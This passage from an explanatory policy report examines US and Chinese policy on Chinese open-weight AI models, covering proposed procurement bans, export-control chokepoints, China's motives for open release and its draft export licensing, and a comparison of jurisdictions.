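Under the report's twelve recommendations, the government would support an American open-weight initiative, set a standard for tracing where models come from, and evaluate Chinese models systematically. It would bar Chinese-developed models from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure and, with a narrow waiver, from federal systems and contract work. Sellers would provide an "AI bill of materials" that identifies the models inside a product.

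With a bill of materials, Cursor's customers would have known about Moonshot's model before an outsider discovered it. The proposed ban is harder to apply, because someone must decide which models count as Chinese. Composer 2 is a Chinese base model that an American company trained further. An American laboratory could also train its own model on DeepSeek's answers without copying any weights. If the ban covers both cases, contractors will have to investigate how their suppliers trained their models, but if it covers only unmodified Chinese weights, they can avoid it with a little fine-tuning.

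The chairmen were arguing for action, as language such as "stolen intelligence" shows, and some of their security evidence is in a classified annex. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and predicted higher costs for American companies and consumers.

### Dependence on foreign models

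The chairmen compare Chinese AI to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through the United States because it was cheap and worked. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later created a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairmen fear that companies will likewise adopt a free AI model, build other systems around it, and then have to accept new terms or pay for an expensive replacement.

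DoorDash's evidence supports only part of this. The company expected to need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. The committees also acknowledged that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

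A company can keep using a model it has downloaded, so it depends on the developer mainly for newer ones. Suppose a firm's downloaded model is three months behind the leading closed models when Chinese developers stop releasing open ones. If nobody else releases a better open model, the firm will be fifteen months behind after a year. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

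#### The argument from cost and competition

Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot build a frontier model, and many cannot afford to rely entirely on closed ones. An article in Just Security argues that if the United States shut down its open-weight development, these users would turn to Chinese models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a commentary on the competition policy blog Truth on the Market, calls for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

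The saving can be large, as AISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5 showed. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, expects companies to choose such savings over security (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

The chairmen partly accept the cost argument, since they want the government to help build an American alternative. A ban before that alternative was ready would leave contractors with weaker or more expensive models. A ban would make most sense for uses where a hidden fault could do serious damage, such as controlling a power grid. It would have much less benefit for uses such as summarising complaints about holiday rentals.

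### What bans and export controls can reach

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right "chokepoints". These are points where a government can stop many people from using a model by regulating a few companies. For open-weight models, the main options are:

| Where the government acts | What it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
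| Developers, before release | Publication by companies under its authority | Releases by foreign developers |
| Download sites | Easy access to the files | Copies on other sites and file-sharing networks |
| Cloud companies | Much commercial use of very large models | People with their own hardware or a foreign supplier |
| Government buyers and contractors | Use in official work | Private companies and criminals |
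| Chip exporters | Some training of later models abroad | Models already published |

Cheung and Wang write that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. They cite Chinese legal scholars who believe that weights on Hugging Face count as published under American law and so can spread freely around the world.

The Commerce Department's Entity List has a similar limit. It restricts what people may export to a listed company, so it can make chips harder for the company to buy, but it doesn't by itself prohibit downloads of the company's models. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025 and still publishes weights. Sanctions under the 1977 emergency law could go further by prohibiting transactions. But that law exempts the exchange of information, and a court might have to decide whether model weights qualify.

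In 2025 the administration considered making American companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach. This would most affect very large models such as K3.1 Pro, which few people can run themselves. A start-up that uses K3.1 Pro through an American cloud service would probably have to change models if its host stopped offering it. A bank with its own data centre could keep using the model, and so could a criminal who rented computers abroad.

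In *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026), Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and John Speed Meyers ask what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Lawmakers would first have to decide whether to prohibit publication, hosting, possession or use. A ban on publication would target a few developers, but a ban on possession would require the government to find files on private computers. The paper also covers what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. A ministry abroad that had built its services on American weights might lose access to later versions.

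Another article in Just Security argues against export controls on open models because they would force developers to check who downloads the models, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. The article recommends that governments assess models one by one. This would spare harmless models, but it only works before release, and the Chinese government decides whether Chinese models are released.

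### Why China supports open weights, and how it may limit them

China's government supports models that anyone can alter, even though it generally wants tight control over information. Cheung and Wang attribute this support largely to China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. When a company publishes a model, developers elsewhere can improve it, and Chinese chip makers can adapt their hardware to run it well.

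Chinese banks, ministries and the armed forces can also run downloaded models offline with secret data, without depending on a foreign supplier that could cut them off. The House committees found a military tender from July 2026 that required DeepSeek. Chinese leaders therefore see open weights as contributing to national security, for much the same reason that German officials value models they can run themselves.

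China's government also hopes to gain influence abroad. Twenty-nine countries became founding members of a Shanghai-based organisation in July. It promises developing countries better access to AI. The law professor Zhang Huibin expects countries that use Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too. *Two Loops*, a paper by the USCC, which advises Congress on China, also describes an industrial motive. Cheap open models help factories adopt AI, and the factories produce data that developers can use to improve their models.

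This agrees with the House finding that open release is a strategy, but companies also have their own reasons. A director at Z.AI said that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's API, so Z.AI had to publish its models to enter the US market. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has withheld some of its strongest models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese developers' long-term ability to make money from open weights as uncertain.

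#### From open release to tiers

Chinese rules from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to control its content, and many must also register it and pass a security assessment. The rules apply to services, so a developer that only publishes a model's weights has fewer duties than a company that offers a chatbot built on them.

Some Chinese scholars want controls on the release itself. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels:

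- Developers would register basic, general-purpose open-source technology with the authorities.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and would face export controls.
- Technology central to national security would normally stay closed.

Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, this rule would have kept K3.1 Pro closed, since that model is good at finding software flaws. The rule might also prevent defenders from using such models to repair their own systems.

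China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

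The exemption reflects the fact that China cannot recall weights it has allowed companies to publish. Licensing could still let officials block the next release before it happens. The effect on openness depends largely on how the ministry uses that power. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared, so the proposal did not immediately stop open releases.

The Chinese draft and the American order to Anthropic have nearly opposite effects. The American order restricted foreigners' access to models that ran on an American company's computers, while published weights remained unrestricted. The Chinese draft would leave that kind of access alone but could restrict the weights. A Chinese developer that wanted to avoid licensing would therefore have a reason to keep its best model closed and sell access to it.

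### Countries that build on other people's models

Most countries have no leading AI developer to regulate, so their main decision is which models to use. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, although the country has close ties with the United States. South Korea has tried to reduce its reliance on foreign models. In August 2025 it chose five teams to develop national models with public support, and the teams planned to release the models as open source.

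The table compares these policies with the EU's.

| Jurisdiction | Aim it puts first | Main instrument | Treatment of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Safety for the most capable models; less paperwork for other open-source ones | AI Act | Lighter duties under a free licence, but no relief for models with systemic risk |
| United States (federal) | Technological lead over China | Voluntary review, export rules and government purchasing | Outside the review as of August 2026; civilian agencies may not use DeepSeek |
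| California and New York | Public information about catastrophic risks | Disclosure laws for frontier developers | No exemption, though most are probably below the computing threshold |
| China | Technological independence and influence abroad | State support and proposed export licensing | Encouraged so far; new releases may need a licence |
| Singapore | Its own AI capability | National AI programme | Used as a base for national models |
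| South Korea | Less reliance on foreign suppliers | Public support for national models | Planned open release of the supported models |
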